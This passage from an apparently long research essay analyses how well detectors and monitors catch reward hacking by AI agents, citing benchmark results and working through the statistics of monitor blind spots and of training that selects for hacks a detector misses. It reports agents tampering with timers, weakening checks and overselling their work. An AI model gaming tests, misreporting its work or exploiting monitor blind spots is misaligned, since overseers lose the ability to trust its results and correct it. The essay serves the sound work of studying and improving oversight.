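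Comparing runs within a task requires several runs of every task, and ten runs reveal little about behaviour that occurs once in a hundred. The comparison also fails when a hack is common. If seven of ten attempts cheat the same way, the three honest attempts are the outliers. Hacks are most likely to be this common on hard problems, such as those where Gui's models searched for the published fix.

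Developers can also score features that a legitimate new solution should leave unchanged. For instance, an agent can write an original algorithm without altering the tests, so a detector could ignore how the code works and measure only what the agent does to the test files. Choosing the right features is difficult. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors that use an image classifier's internal features to recognise images from a different distribution than the training data. Keeping only the most relevant features raised the AUROC of a Mahalanobis-distance detector by more than 10 points on average. But selecting those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and a selection that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others.

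Li and colleagues also show that a model may not have learned the necessary feature at all. A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks had not learned what separates cats from dogs, and a detector using its features identified dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 0.537. A detector that checks agents' runs using a model's internal features faces the same risk if that model never had to distinguish honest work from hacks. Choosing the features by hand requires the same advance knowledge as the evaluator stress test.

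Opryshko and colleagues judge an experience by its predicted consequences rather than its novelty. When a reward is surprising, their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It estimates how much reward each copy will earn, using a reward model and value estimates learned so far, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. In Box Moving, this let the agent learn from the harmless +5 and avoid the harmful one.

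The method made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower in the robot tasks, and it needs hack-free data at the start. In a task where stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered, it worked only with a model that tracked which tomatoes were actually watered. The method can let legitimate new behaviour through, but only because it uses a fairly accurate estimate of what the designers value.

### The most that any detector can achieve

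All these replies change what the detector measures. Whatever it measures, it can separate hacks from acceptable runs only to the extent that they differ in the data it receives.

Let *P* be the probability distribution of that data for acceptable runs, and *Q* the distribution for hacks. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set *A* of observations:

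TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over *A* of |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)|.

A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set *A*. Its recall is *Q*(*A*) and its false-positive rate is *P*(*A*), so

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

This holds for every detector, including one that knows both distributions perfectly. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the distributions is at most √(*D*/2), where *D* is their KL divergence. If *D* is 0.02 nats, the distance is at most 0.1. Recall is then at most 11 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and AUROC cannot exceed 0.595.

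The true ceiling in this example is lower still. A detector's verdict is a summary of its data, and summarising data cannot increase the KL divergence. If *r* is the recall and *D* is measured from hacks to acceptable runs, then

*r* ln(*r*/0.01) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/0.99) ≤ 0.02,

which limits *r* to about 3.6 per cent.

The divergence in these formulas is measured over everything the detector receives about a run. KL divergence adds up over steps, so a hack that diverges from honest work by an average of 0.02 nats per step reaches 2 nats over 100 steps. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance at 1, which is no restriction because that distance can never exceed 1. The bound is low only when the whole run resembles honest work.

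The divergence between an agent's policy and the trusted policy is also the wrong measure here, because a small divergence does not make the agent's hacks hard to detect. Suppose an agent behaves exactly like the trusted policy in 99 per cent of runs and hacks in the rest. The total variation distance between the two policies' runs is at most 0.01, yet the hacks may be completely unlike honest work and easy to catch. A small divergence can still limit how much true reward the agent loses.

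Giving a detector more information can raise the best performance it could achieve and never lowers it. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) in effect tested this by taking information away. The researchers rewrote agents' reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, left the technical actions unchanged, and asked a language model to rate how suspicious each run was. AUROC fell by about 0.02 overall. The stated reasoning contributed more to detection when the actions looked legitimate, with AUROC falling by 0.04 for hacks that simplified an algorithm and by 0.03 for those that exploited loopholes in a task's constraints.

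### No guarantee without assumptions about hacks

The total variation distance between the distributions of hacking runs and acceptable runs limits how well any detector can tell them apart, even one built with information about how hacks behave. An anomaly detector is built with information about acceptable runs only, so it can perform at chance even when the two kinds of run are perfectly distinguishable.

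In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that, under a mild technical condition, for any score computed from a single observation, some distribution differs from the normal one but has the same distribution of scores. At every threshold, a detector using that score flags observations from the two distributions equally often, so it does no better than guessing.

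One of their examples can be restated in terms of agents. Suppose a detector records two measurements of each run, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Among acceptable runs, they are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The anomaly score −log *p* therefore depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Suppose also that hacks have the same distribution of distances from the centre, but *x*₁ always equals *x*₂. The detector's AUROC is then 0.5. A rule that flags equal measurements would catch every hack with essentially no false alarms, because the total variation distance between hacks and acceptable runs is 1. However, that rule would miss hacks in which *x*₁ is always the negative of *x*₂.

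The theorem rules out a detector that works against every possible hack, but it does not show that real hacks fall into a given detector's blind spot. A hack that arose without regard to the detector would match the normal distribution of scores only by coincidence, whereas an agent that optimises against the detector could find hacks that match it. A claim about a detector's performance therefore means little unless developers state which hacks it is meant to catch. Developers can also examine many runs from one agent together, since a hundred points that all lie on one line are obviously abnormal even if each has an ordinary score.

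### Why a perfect model of normal behaviour can still mis-rank anomalies

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that building a better model of normal behaviour may not be enough to fix detection failures, because probability density depends on how the data are described.

Suppose the duration of acceptable runs has density e^(−*t*), where *t* is in hours. A six-minute run has density 0.90 and a one-hour run has density 0.37, so the longer run looks more anomalous. If the developers record the logarithm of the duration instead, the density becomes *t*e^(−*t*). The six-minute run now has density 0.09 and the one-hour run still has 0.37, so the shorter run looks more anomalous, even though both models describe the same runs perfectly. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak conditions, some reversible change in how the data are recorded can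 produce almost any ranking.

This applies most directly to detectors that estimate a density over continuous quantities, such as a network's internal features. It does not apply to the 2022 detectors, because the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances compare two policies' probabilities for the same actions, and a reversible change of description affects both equally. It also does not apply directly to an agent's commands, which are discrete, but Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar choice arises in deciding which discrete items count as the same. For example, editing a test file may be common if the detector records it as "edit a file", but rare if test files have their own category.

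The two papers disagree about why detectors fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues reply that an observation with zero probability under normal behaviour keeps zero probability however it is described. A perfect model would therefore detect any anomaly that never occurs in normal data, so they blame the failures on errors in the model, which can be very small. Suppose normal behaviour consists of a million equally likely outcomes, and a model wrongly moves 1 per cent of the probability to 10,000 abnormal ones. Each abnormal outcome then has a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 of each normal outcome, so the model ranks every abnormal outcome as more normal than any normal one. Yet its average log-probability on normal data, the usual measure of such a model, falls only from −13.82 to −13.83.

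Le Lan and Dinh doubt that normal and abnormal data are ever completely separate, because even slight random noise makes them overlap. For agents, whether normal behaviour and hacks overlap depends on what is used as the reference for normal behaviour. A language model usually gives every possible sequence of text some probability, so a trusted policy of this kind never completely rules out a hack. A reference made up of runs that people have accepted could exclude hacks completely, but only if the record of a run always contains enough information to determine whether the run was a hack.

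### When a detector can learn from acceptable runs alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when a detector trained only on normal data can approach the lowest possible error as the amount of training data grows. They require the same learning method to succeed for every combination of normal and abnormal distributions in some class, and prove that no method can if the class includes all combinations.

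The main obstacle is that the same behaviour can appear in both acceptable runs and hacks. For example, a pattern might appear in 10 per cent of acceptable runs and 50 per cent of hacks. If hacks make up 1 per cent of all runs, flagging the pattern causes false alarms in 9.9 per cent of runs and catches hacks in only 0.5 per cent, so there are fewer errors without the flag. If half of all runs are hacks, flagging causes false alarms in 5 per cent of runs and catches hacks in 25 per cent, so the flag is worthwhile. The better rule therefore depends on how common hacks are, which cannot be estimated from acceptable runs alone. AUROC does not depend on how common hacks are, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar negative results for it, since the best ranking can still depend on which hacks occur.

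Even when normal data and anomalies do not overlap, learning to detect anomalies can remain impossible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Any finite sample of normal data leaves gaps where anomalies might lie. Learning becomes possible if a known minimum distance separates normal data from anomalies. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a reference run and flag the rest. It never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as more reference runs are added.

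The reference may have to be very large. With ten features, each ranging over ten times the minimum distance, a grid with cells as wide as the minimum distance has ten billion cells. The assumption that there is a minimum distance is also least plausible for the hacks that most resemble honest work.

"Not learnable" in these theorems means that no method is certain to approach the best possible error in every case, but a detector can still be useful in many cases. Fang and colleagues also give a condition for learning to succeed when there are finitely many possible normal distributions. For each distribution, a single detector must come close to both the lowest possible false-positive rate and the lowest possible miss rate for every kind of anomaly in the class. They conclude that different settings need different detectors.

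Even the favourable results depend on the assumption that normal behaviour in use follows the same distribution as the reference, and the novelty argument is that it does not. If a more capable agent invents a correct solution that is further from every reference run than the minimum distance, Garov and Chaudhuri's detector will flag it, no matter how many of the older agent's runs the reference contains.

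## How well detectors work on agents that were not trained against them

No detector works against every possible hack, but developers mainly need one that works against the hacks their agents produce. In static tests from 2025 and 2026, the best detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on reward hacks.

Few of these detectors are anomaly detectors in the strict sense. Most are language models that judge whether a run fits a description of reward hacking, or classifiers trained on labelled hacks. The high scores therefore mostly measure how well a detector recognises behaviour that somebody has already described or labelled. The designs closest to anomaly detection compare runs with one another or with an earlier stage of training.

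### Language models as judges

*RH-Detect* reports the broadest comparison, covering six off-the-shelf language models. Each model received the same instructions, which described reward hacking and listed examples, and estimated the probability that each case was a hack. The scores come from six of the benchmark's eleven datasets and cover 5,021 cases, about half of them hacks.

Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, 0.962, and flagged 3.5 per cent of acceptable cases at a threshold of 0.5. GPT-5 Nano had an AUROC of 0.817 and flagged 35 per cent of acceptable cases. Judging the whole set with one model cost less than five dollars. The four strongest models that covered all six datasets classified 98 to 100 per cent of cases correctly when the hack altered the code that computes the reward. Their accuracy fell to between 54 and 72 per cent when the hack interfered with part of the surrounding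 system, such as a time limit, although that category had at most 43 cases.

Pooling datasets can inflate a detector's AUROC, because the the pooled score also counts easy comparisons between a blatant hack from one dataset and a plainly honest answer from another. Computing AUROC separately for each dataset and averaging the results lowers Qwen's score to 0.943 and puts Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ahead at 0.951.

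Many of the cases are single answers to short tasks. Only two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, record agents using tools over many steps. On these two, the same four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other four datasets, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. The two groups of datasets also differ in length, types of hack and methods of labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. The gap could be wider for very long runs, because the researchers left out records of more than 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), including 153 of the 572 MALT cases.

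METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built the MALT dataset in 2025 to check its own monitors. The full dataset has 10,919 records of agents doing software and research tasks, including 103 in which an agent tried to bypass or ignore a task's constraints without being prompted to. METR found possible reward hacks by looking for anomalous scores, searching for keywords and using automated classification, then reviewed each one by hand. The search for anomalous scores is anomaly detection in the strict sense, but METR used it only to find candidates for people to check.

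METR tested language models with a simple prompt as monitors on these records. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting reward hacking. The best monitors caught 87 per cent of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, which METR estimated was about as much as its researchers could handle during an evaluation.

Some of the misses were surprising. One agent, asked to speed up a program, instead tampered with the clock that measured its speed. The monitor in that case, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and reported that the agent had not interfered with the timing. The record contained evidence of the tampering, so the error came from the detector rather than from missing data. METR expects better prompts and more capable monitors to reduce such failures.

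### How much depends on the agent's stated reasoning

*Terminal Wrench* describes a dataset of 3,632 hacks and 2,352 honest runs by agents working through a command line. The hacks come from agents told to look for ways to pass a task's checks without solving it as intended. Besides rewriting the agents' reasoning, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge a version of each hack that kept only the agent's actions and their results.

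In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a much smaller detector on the same dataset. Their network has 14 million parameters and maps each run to a point. The distance between two points reflects whether the runs differ in three respects: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it hacked, and whether anyone had told it to hack. A simple classifier then separates hacks from other runs. Training took 15 hours on a laptop, and checking a run this way costs very roughly a ten-thousandth as much as using GPT-5.4.

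| Detector | Form of the record | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Original | 0.968 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | Reasoning rewritten | 0.947 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Actions and results only | 0.917 | 44% |
| Small network, trained with reasoning | Reasoning rewritten | 0.947 | 83% |
| Small network, trained with reasoning | Actions and results only | 0.621 | 9% |
| Small network, trained on actions | Actions and results only | 0.763 | 23% |

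AUROC makes the loss look small. For GPT-5.4, it falls by only 0.05 when the original record is reduced to the actions alone, while recall falls by almost half.

The 82 per cent figure is too high because, as Belenky and colleagues point out, the instruction to hack is still visible in the original records. A classifier that uses only which words occur in the first two actions can reach an AUROC of about 0.97 on those records. Part of the drop from 82 to 62 per cent therefore comes from removing that clue. Even after the rewriting, 34 per cent of the hacking runs seemed to refer to the agent's assignment, and Belenky and colleagues discarded them before training their network.

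The network's rows are not directly comparable with those for GPT-5.4, because the network's test also included agents that were told to hack but didn't. On a shared set of 442 runs, the network caught 91 per cent of hacks at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, and GPT-5.4 caught 71 per cent. A classifier that needs little compute can match or beat a large language model on hacks similar to those it trained on.

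The network trained on actions alone caught fewer than one hack in four. It tended to catch runs where the agent inspected the task's checks and to miss runs that looked like ordinary file browsing. GPT-5.4 caught 44 per cent from similar records, so the actions contain evidence that the small network did not use. From actions alone, GPT-5.4 was better at recognising its own hacks (AUROC 0.95) than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.88).

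Other tests gave mixed results on how much the reasoning matters. METR found that hiding it made little difference to the detection of reward hacks, probably because an attempted hack shows up in the agent's code, but METR had only a few hacks with visible reasoning. In *RH-Detect*, removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised that of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849. Developers therefore have to test the combination of detector and record that they plan to use.

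### Classifiers trained on labelled hacks

Belenky and colleagues tested their network on new tasks, but the hacks came from the same dataset and the same three agents as in training. Results can be much worse when the hacks come from elsewhere. *RH-Detect* trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five of six datasets and tested it on the sixth, holding out each in turn. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks with exploitable scoring rules, it lowered AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729.

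The same kind of classifier, when trained on all six datasets and tested on new cases from them, had an AUROC of 0.997. A developer who ran only that test would see almost no errors and learn little about how well the classifier detects unfamiliar hacks.

A classifier can also use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They made one version of each with ordinary instructions and another with School of Reward Hacks. Their detector works in four steps:

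1. Record the activations in the model's last four layers as it writes each token.
2. Re-express them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations through features of which only a few are active at once.
3. Use a linear classifier to estimate, for each token and layer, the probability that the activations come from the hacking version.
4. Average these probabilities and flag the response if the average is at least 0.5.

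Wilhelm and colleagues tested the detector on other versions of the models, trained on mixtures containing 5 to 90 per cent reward hacks. Its F1 score, measured against GPT-4o's label for each answer, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The signal often appeared early in a model's reasoning, so a developer could in principle stop a response before the model finished it.

The classifier needs examples from a hacking model, so it is not an anomaly detector. Because it learned to tell two versions of a model apart, it may partly respond to effects of the fine-tuning other than reward hacking. All the reward hacks also came from a single dataset, so it is unclear how the detector would handle a coding agent that cheats on its tests.

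### Comparing runs with one another

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to anomaly detection. They studied training in which a language model scores open-ended answers against written criteria. To know when hacking began, they added a fault to the scoring, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model being trained learned to exploit the fault in six of eight runs.

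Their detector is a language-model agent that examines the training logs without being told about the fault. It compares late outputs with early ones, which serve as the reference much as a trusted policy does. It then proposes a shortcut that the model may have learned, counts how often the shortcut occurs and narrows down when it became common. The agent also has a tool that checks for signs of known biases.

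The best version of the detector found the onset of hacking in all six runs, and in five of them its estimate was within 16 training steps of the reference date. Monitors that judged each step in isolation missed the onset in three runs. A steady rise in self-praise over hundreds of steps is easier to see than a single self-praising answer, which may look unremarkable.

General-purpose coding agents with access to the same logs also identified hacking in all six runs, but they were mostly less accurate about when it began. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from being able to compare stages of training. Because all six runs contained hacking, the results measure how accurately a detector dates the onset, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

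*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) describes Meerkat, a system that searches large collections of finished runs for violations. Meerkat combines two methods. It groups similar runs, which makes it easier to contrast suspicious runs with ordinary ones, and it gives the groups to a language-model agent along with a plain-language description of what counts as a violation.

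Meerkat was consistently but only modestly better than judging each run separately at detecting labelled hacks of coding tests. It made a larger difference in an audit of real runs on CyBench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. It found 16 cases of cheating among 464 successful runs (3.4 per cent), about four times the rate earlier audits estimated.

Users' reactions can also reveal unknown misbehaviour, and *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models at OpenAI use them to find and diagnose it. Like anomaly detection, this method requires no list of known faults, but it can only work if the misbehaviour changes what users say, so it misses hacked results that satisfy the user.

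### How many flags are correct

About half the cases in *RH-Detect* are hacks, whereas hacks are much rarer in ordinary use. If *p* is the share of runs that are hacks, then

correct flags / false alarms = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (recall / false-positive rate).

On the rewritten *Terminal Wrench* records, GPT-5.4 had 62 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. If 2 per cent of 10,000 runs were hacks, a detector with those rates would catch 124 of the 200 hacks and wrongly flag 490 of the other 9,800 runs. About 20 per cent of its 614 flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.3 per cent.

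A rate of 2 per cent is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used language-model judges to check 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds. In "overselling", an agent makes false or overconfident claims about its work, and in "monitor evasion", it weakens checks or reviews without permission. Both overlap with reward hacking but are not identical to it. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

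In a public dataset called SWE-chat, 1.8 per cent of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9 per cent contained severe monitor evasion. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1 and 0.0 per cent. False alarms by the judges could account for part of a rate as low as 2 per cent, though Zhang designed the procedure to avoid them in severe cases. The judges flagged almost nothing in more than 3,600 of Transluce's sessions, which suggests that false alarms were rare, at least on that kind of work.

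The difference between the two collections matters when choosing a threshold. At a hacking rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector in the example would catch about 6 hacks in 10,000 runs and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. Hacking may also be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If hacking is becoming rarer, detectors will have fewer hacks to miss, but a larger share of their flags will be false unless they improve too.

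These calculations count a flag as useful if it points to a hack, but a reviewer still has to recognise the hack. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors tried to tell sabotaged research from honest research. After 90 minutes their AUROC was 0.59, little better than chance. At one threshold they caught 51 per cent of the sabotaged records and flagged 31 per cent of the honest ones. At those rates, if 1 per cent of records were sabotaged, only about 1.6 per cent of flags would be correct.

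If reviewers with the same error rates examined the 614 flagged runs, and their errors were unrelated to the detector's, they would uphold about 63 of the 124 correct flags and 152 of the 490 false alarms. The share of correct flags would rise from 20 to 29 per cent, but the reviewers would clear about half the hacks the detector caught. At 90 minutes a run, the work would take about 920 hours. These error rates are a pessimistic assumption, because sabotage is probably harder to recognise than most reward hacks.

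Using AI as the reviewer saves time but still produces many false alarms. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on another study, AI models caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking in agents' logs. They also raised three false alarms for every two real catches, so 40 per cent of their flags were correct.

Thorough investigation is also expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by a group of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. Spending that much may be reasonable after a serious incident, but not every time a detector flags something.

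### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI already monitors agents that its own staff use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and worked on the model's alignment over long tasks. It also added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of an agent's steps, and gave users more visibility and control. It then restored limited access.

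A monitor can catch only the hacks in runs that reach it, so its coverage matters as well as its recall. If 90 per cent of runs pass through a monitor with 80 per cent recall, it catches 72 per cent of all hacks, assuming that hacks are equally common in the runs it does not check. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring system, partly to estimate its coverage, and found several previously unknown weaknesses (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). OpenAI stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

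Even with complete coverage, OpenAI could not calculate its monitor's recall, because it would not know how many hacks had gone unnoticed. Benchmark examples are labelled, but a company monitoring its own agents learns of hacks only from the monitor's flags and from incidents people happen to report.

### What a static score leaves out

Benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem, because they measure recall against the hacks that researchers managed to find. Suppose an audit finds four hacks and a detector flags all four, so its measured recall is 100 per cent. If a better search then finds 12 more that the detector missed, its recall was really 25 per cent. Stein and colleagues found a fourfold increase on CyBench, so corrections of this size are possible. In MALT, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack" also favours runs in which the agent is open about its actions.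 METR's monitors missed a few obvious hacks, which METR discovered only by using other methods.

A static score is also measured on a fixed mix of hacks, which an agent could change. METR warns that its results may overstate monitors' true performance if models learn to hide their intentions, and *RH-Detect* lists tests against adversarial policies as future work. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of hack. Detector A has an 80 per cent chance of catching each hack, whatever its kind, while detector B always catches four kinds and never catches the fifth. Both have a static recall of 80 per cent, but if an agent came to use only the fifth kind, A would still catch about 80 per cent of its hacks and B would catch none.

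## How optimisation selects for the hacks a detector misses

An agent trained on a detector's verdict can learn to use only the hacks that the detector misses, because those hacks earn as much reward as genuine repairs. Wang and colleagues describe proxies as compressions that give the same score to many different behaviours.

The process that exploits the detector can be very simple. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) notes that the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights). The detector also comes under some optimisation pressure when it has no part in the reward, for example if developers use it to decide whether to abort a training run. A developer who abandons five training runs that produce many flags and keeps a sixth that produces few has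 selected for a low flag count. The sixth agent may hack less, or its hacks may be harder to detect.

### Searching for a hack that escapes

Suppose an agent can try *k* distinct hacks that all pass the tests, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of escaping a detector with 98 per cent recall. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is 18 per cent for 10 hacks, 51 per cent for 35 and 87 per cent for 100.

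To use the result, the agent or the training algorithm also needs information about which hack escaped. During training, the reward provides it. A deployed agent may never learn whether a detector flagged its run, and then it cannot tell the successful hack from the other 34.

The formula holds only if the detector's errors are independent, which they seldom are. If 100 hacks fall into ten families, and the detector either catches or misses each family as a whole, the chance that at least one hack escapes is 18 per cent, the same as for ten independent hacks. If the detector either catches or misses all 100 together, the chance is 2 per cent. The expected number of escaping hacks is two in every case, so correlated errors make an escape less likely but let more hacks through when one occurs.

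Real checkers show this pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that score language models' answers during training. In one audit it cites, an automated attacker looked for incorrect patches that a coding benchmark's tests would accept. It succeeded on 18.4 per cent of tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5 per cent with repeated attempts. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the first rate, two attempts would have reached 33 per cent. Repeated attempts probably helped less than this because some tasks have weak tests and others do not.

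Correlation also limits the benefit of combining detectors. If two detectors each miss 2 per cent of hacks independently, both miss the same hack only 0.04 per cent of the time. An agent would then have to try about 1,730 distinct hacks, instead of 35, to have an even chance of getting one past both detectors. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges provided only about two independent votes between them.

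### How training changes the mix of hacks

A search can find a hack that the detector misses, and training can then make that hack common. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning to natural selection, because strategies that earn more than the average reward become more common. In one form of training it analyses, each update multiplies a strategy's share of runs by exp(η × *A*) and then rescales all the shares to add up to 1. Here η is the size of the update and *A* is the strategy's reward minus the average.

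If rewards stay fixed, the effects of successive updates multiply together, and the average reward cancels out when the shares are rescaled. Each strategy's share is then proportional to its initial share times exp(*s* × reward), where *s*, the accumulated optimisation pressure, is the sum of the update sizes.

Suppose 99 per cent of the coding agent's runs are honest and 1 per cent are hacks. Honest runs earn 0.6 on average, because the agent repairs six bugs in ten. The detector catches 98 per cent of the hacks, which then earn −1. It always misses the other 2 per cent, which earn 1. After pressure *s*, its recall on the remaining hacks is

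0.98e^(−*s*) / (0.98e^(−*s*) + 0.02e^*s*).

| Pressure *s* | Hacks as a share of runs | Recall on those hacks | Hacks if there were no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| 1.95 | 0.09% | 50% | 2.2% |
| 2.64 | 0.07% | 20% | 2.8% |
| 3.04 | 0.08% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 9.78 | 1% | almost 0 | 34% |
| 21.3 | 50% | almost 0 | 98% |

Hacking at first falls to about a fourteenth of its initial level, but by then the detector's recall is only 20 per cent. A developer who watched only the flags would see continual improvement, from 98 flagged hacks in 10,000 runs to one or two and then to practically none. Yet by *s* = 9.78, hacks are as common as they were at the start, and almost none are flagged.

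Missed hacks become as common as honest runs at *s* = 21.3. With no detector, hacks would reach that point at *s* = 11.5, so the detector delays it but does not prevent it. The delay is ln(50)/0.4 = 9.8, where 50 is one divided by the miss rate and 0.4 is the difference in reward between a missed hack and an honest run. Cutting the miss rate tenfold, to 0.2 per cent, would lengthen the delay by only ln(10)/0.4 = 5.8.

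A heavier penalty does not delay the point at which missed hacks equal honest runs, because missed hacks never incur it. If flagged hacks earned −10, recall would fall to 50 per cent sooner, at *s* = 0.35, but missed hacks would still equal honest runs at *s* = 21.3. False alarms bring that point forward by lowering the average reward of honest runs. If the detector flagged 5 per cent of honest runs, with the original penalty, the average reward across all honest runs would fall to 0.52 and missed hacks would equal honest runs at *s* = 17.7.

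These values of *s* do not translate directly into numbers of training steps. Rad and colleagues also analyse a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, in which a strategy's growth depends more strongly on how common it already is. If only two strategies compete, one with a share of 0.02 per cent would at first grow about 5,000 times more slowly than under the exponential rule, though the strategy with the higher reward would still win eventually.

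If the agent repaired every bug, honest runs and missed hacks would both earn 1, and missed hacks would never gain on honest runs. But the average honest reward of 0.6 can understate the advantage of hacking on some bugs. Suppose the agent always repairs 60 per cent of bugs and never repairs the other 40 per cent. On the bugs it cannot repair, a missed hack earns 1 more than an honest attempt, instead of 0.4 more, and missed hacks become as common as honest attempts at *s* = 8.5. Gupta and Joshi report that when agents could alter their own checker, hacking succeeded most readily where legitimate reward was scarce.

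The takeover also cannot happen if the detector catches every hack, but in this example one missed hack in 5,000 runs was enough to start it. If the detector misses some hacks that get more reward than honest work, the remaining option is to cap *s*.

### How a KL penalty caps the pressure

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for KL divergence from the initial policy. If strategy *i* has initial share *p*ᵢ, new share *q*ᵢ and reward *r*ᵢ, training then maximises

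Σ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − β Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The shares must add up to 1, so at the maximum, moving a little probability from one strategy to another gains nothing. This means that *r*ᵢ − β ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) has the same value for every strategy, and therefore *q*ᵢ is proportional to *p*ᵢ exp(*r*ᵢ/β). This is the reweighting formula with *s* = 1/β. However long training continues, the best policy under the penalty is the one at that value of *s*.

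With β = 0.1, the pressure stops at 10 and hacks settle at about 1.1 per cent of runs. Raising β to 0.5 stops the pressure at 2 and reduces hacks to about 0.09 per cent. The same cap also limits honest learning. If 1 per cent of the initial runs used a better honest technique that earns 0.9 instead of 0.6, that technique would reach about 17 per cent of runs with β = 0.1 but only 1.8 per cent with β = 0.5. The appropriate β also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

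Even a modest divergence from the initial policy can allow many missed hacks. If they start at 0.02 per cent of runs, they could reach 10 per cent at a divergence of about 0.5 nats and 50 per cent at about 3.6 nats. For comparison, choosing the best of a thousand attempts produces a divergence of about 6 nats. Any guarantee based on limiting divergence would need a limit low enough to rule out this growth.

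How far a model can diverge from its starting point without collapsing also varies. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the policy stayed close to its starting point. A version that instead encouraged varied outputs, with no reference policy, severely overoptimised a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar divergences without immediately collapsing.

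### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation curves

Selecting for hacks that a detector misses is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. They also apply David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of four ways a proxy can fail under optimisation.

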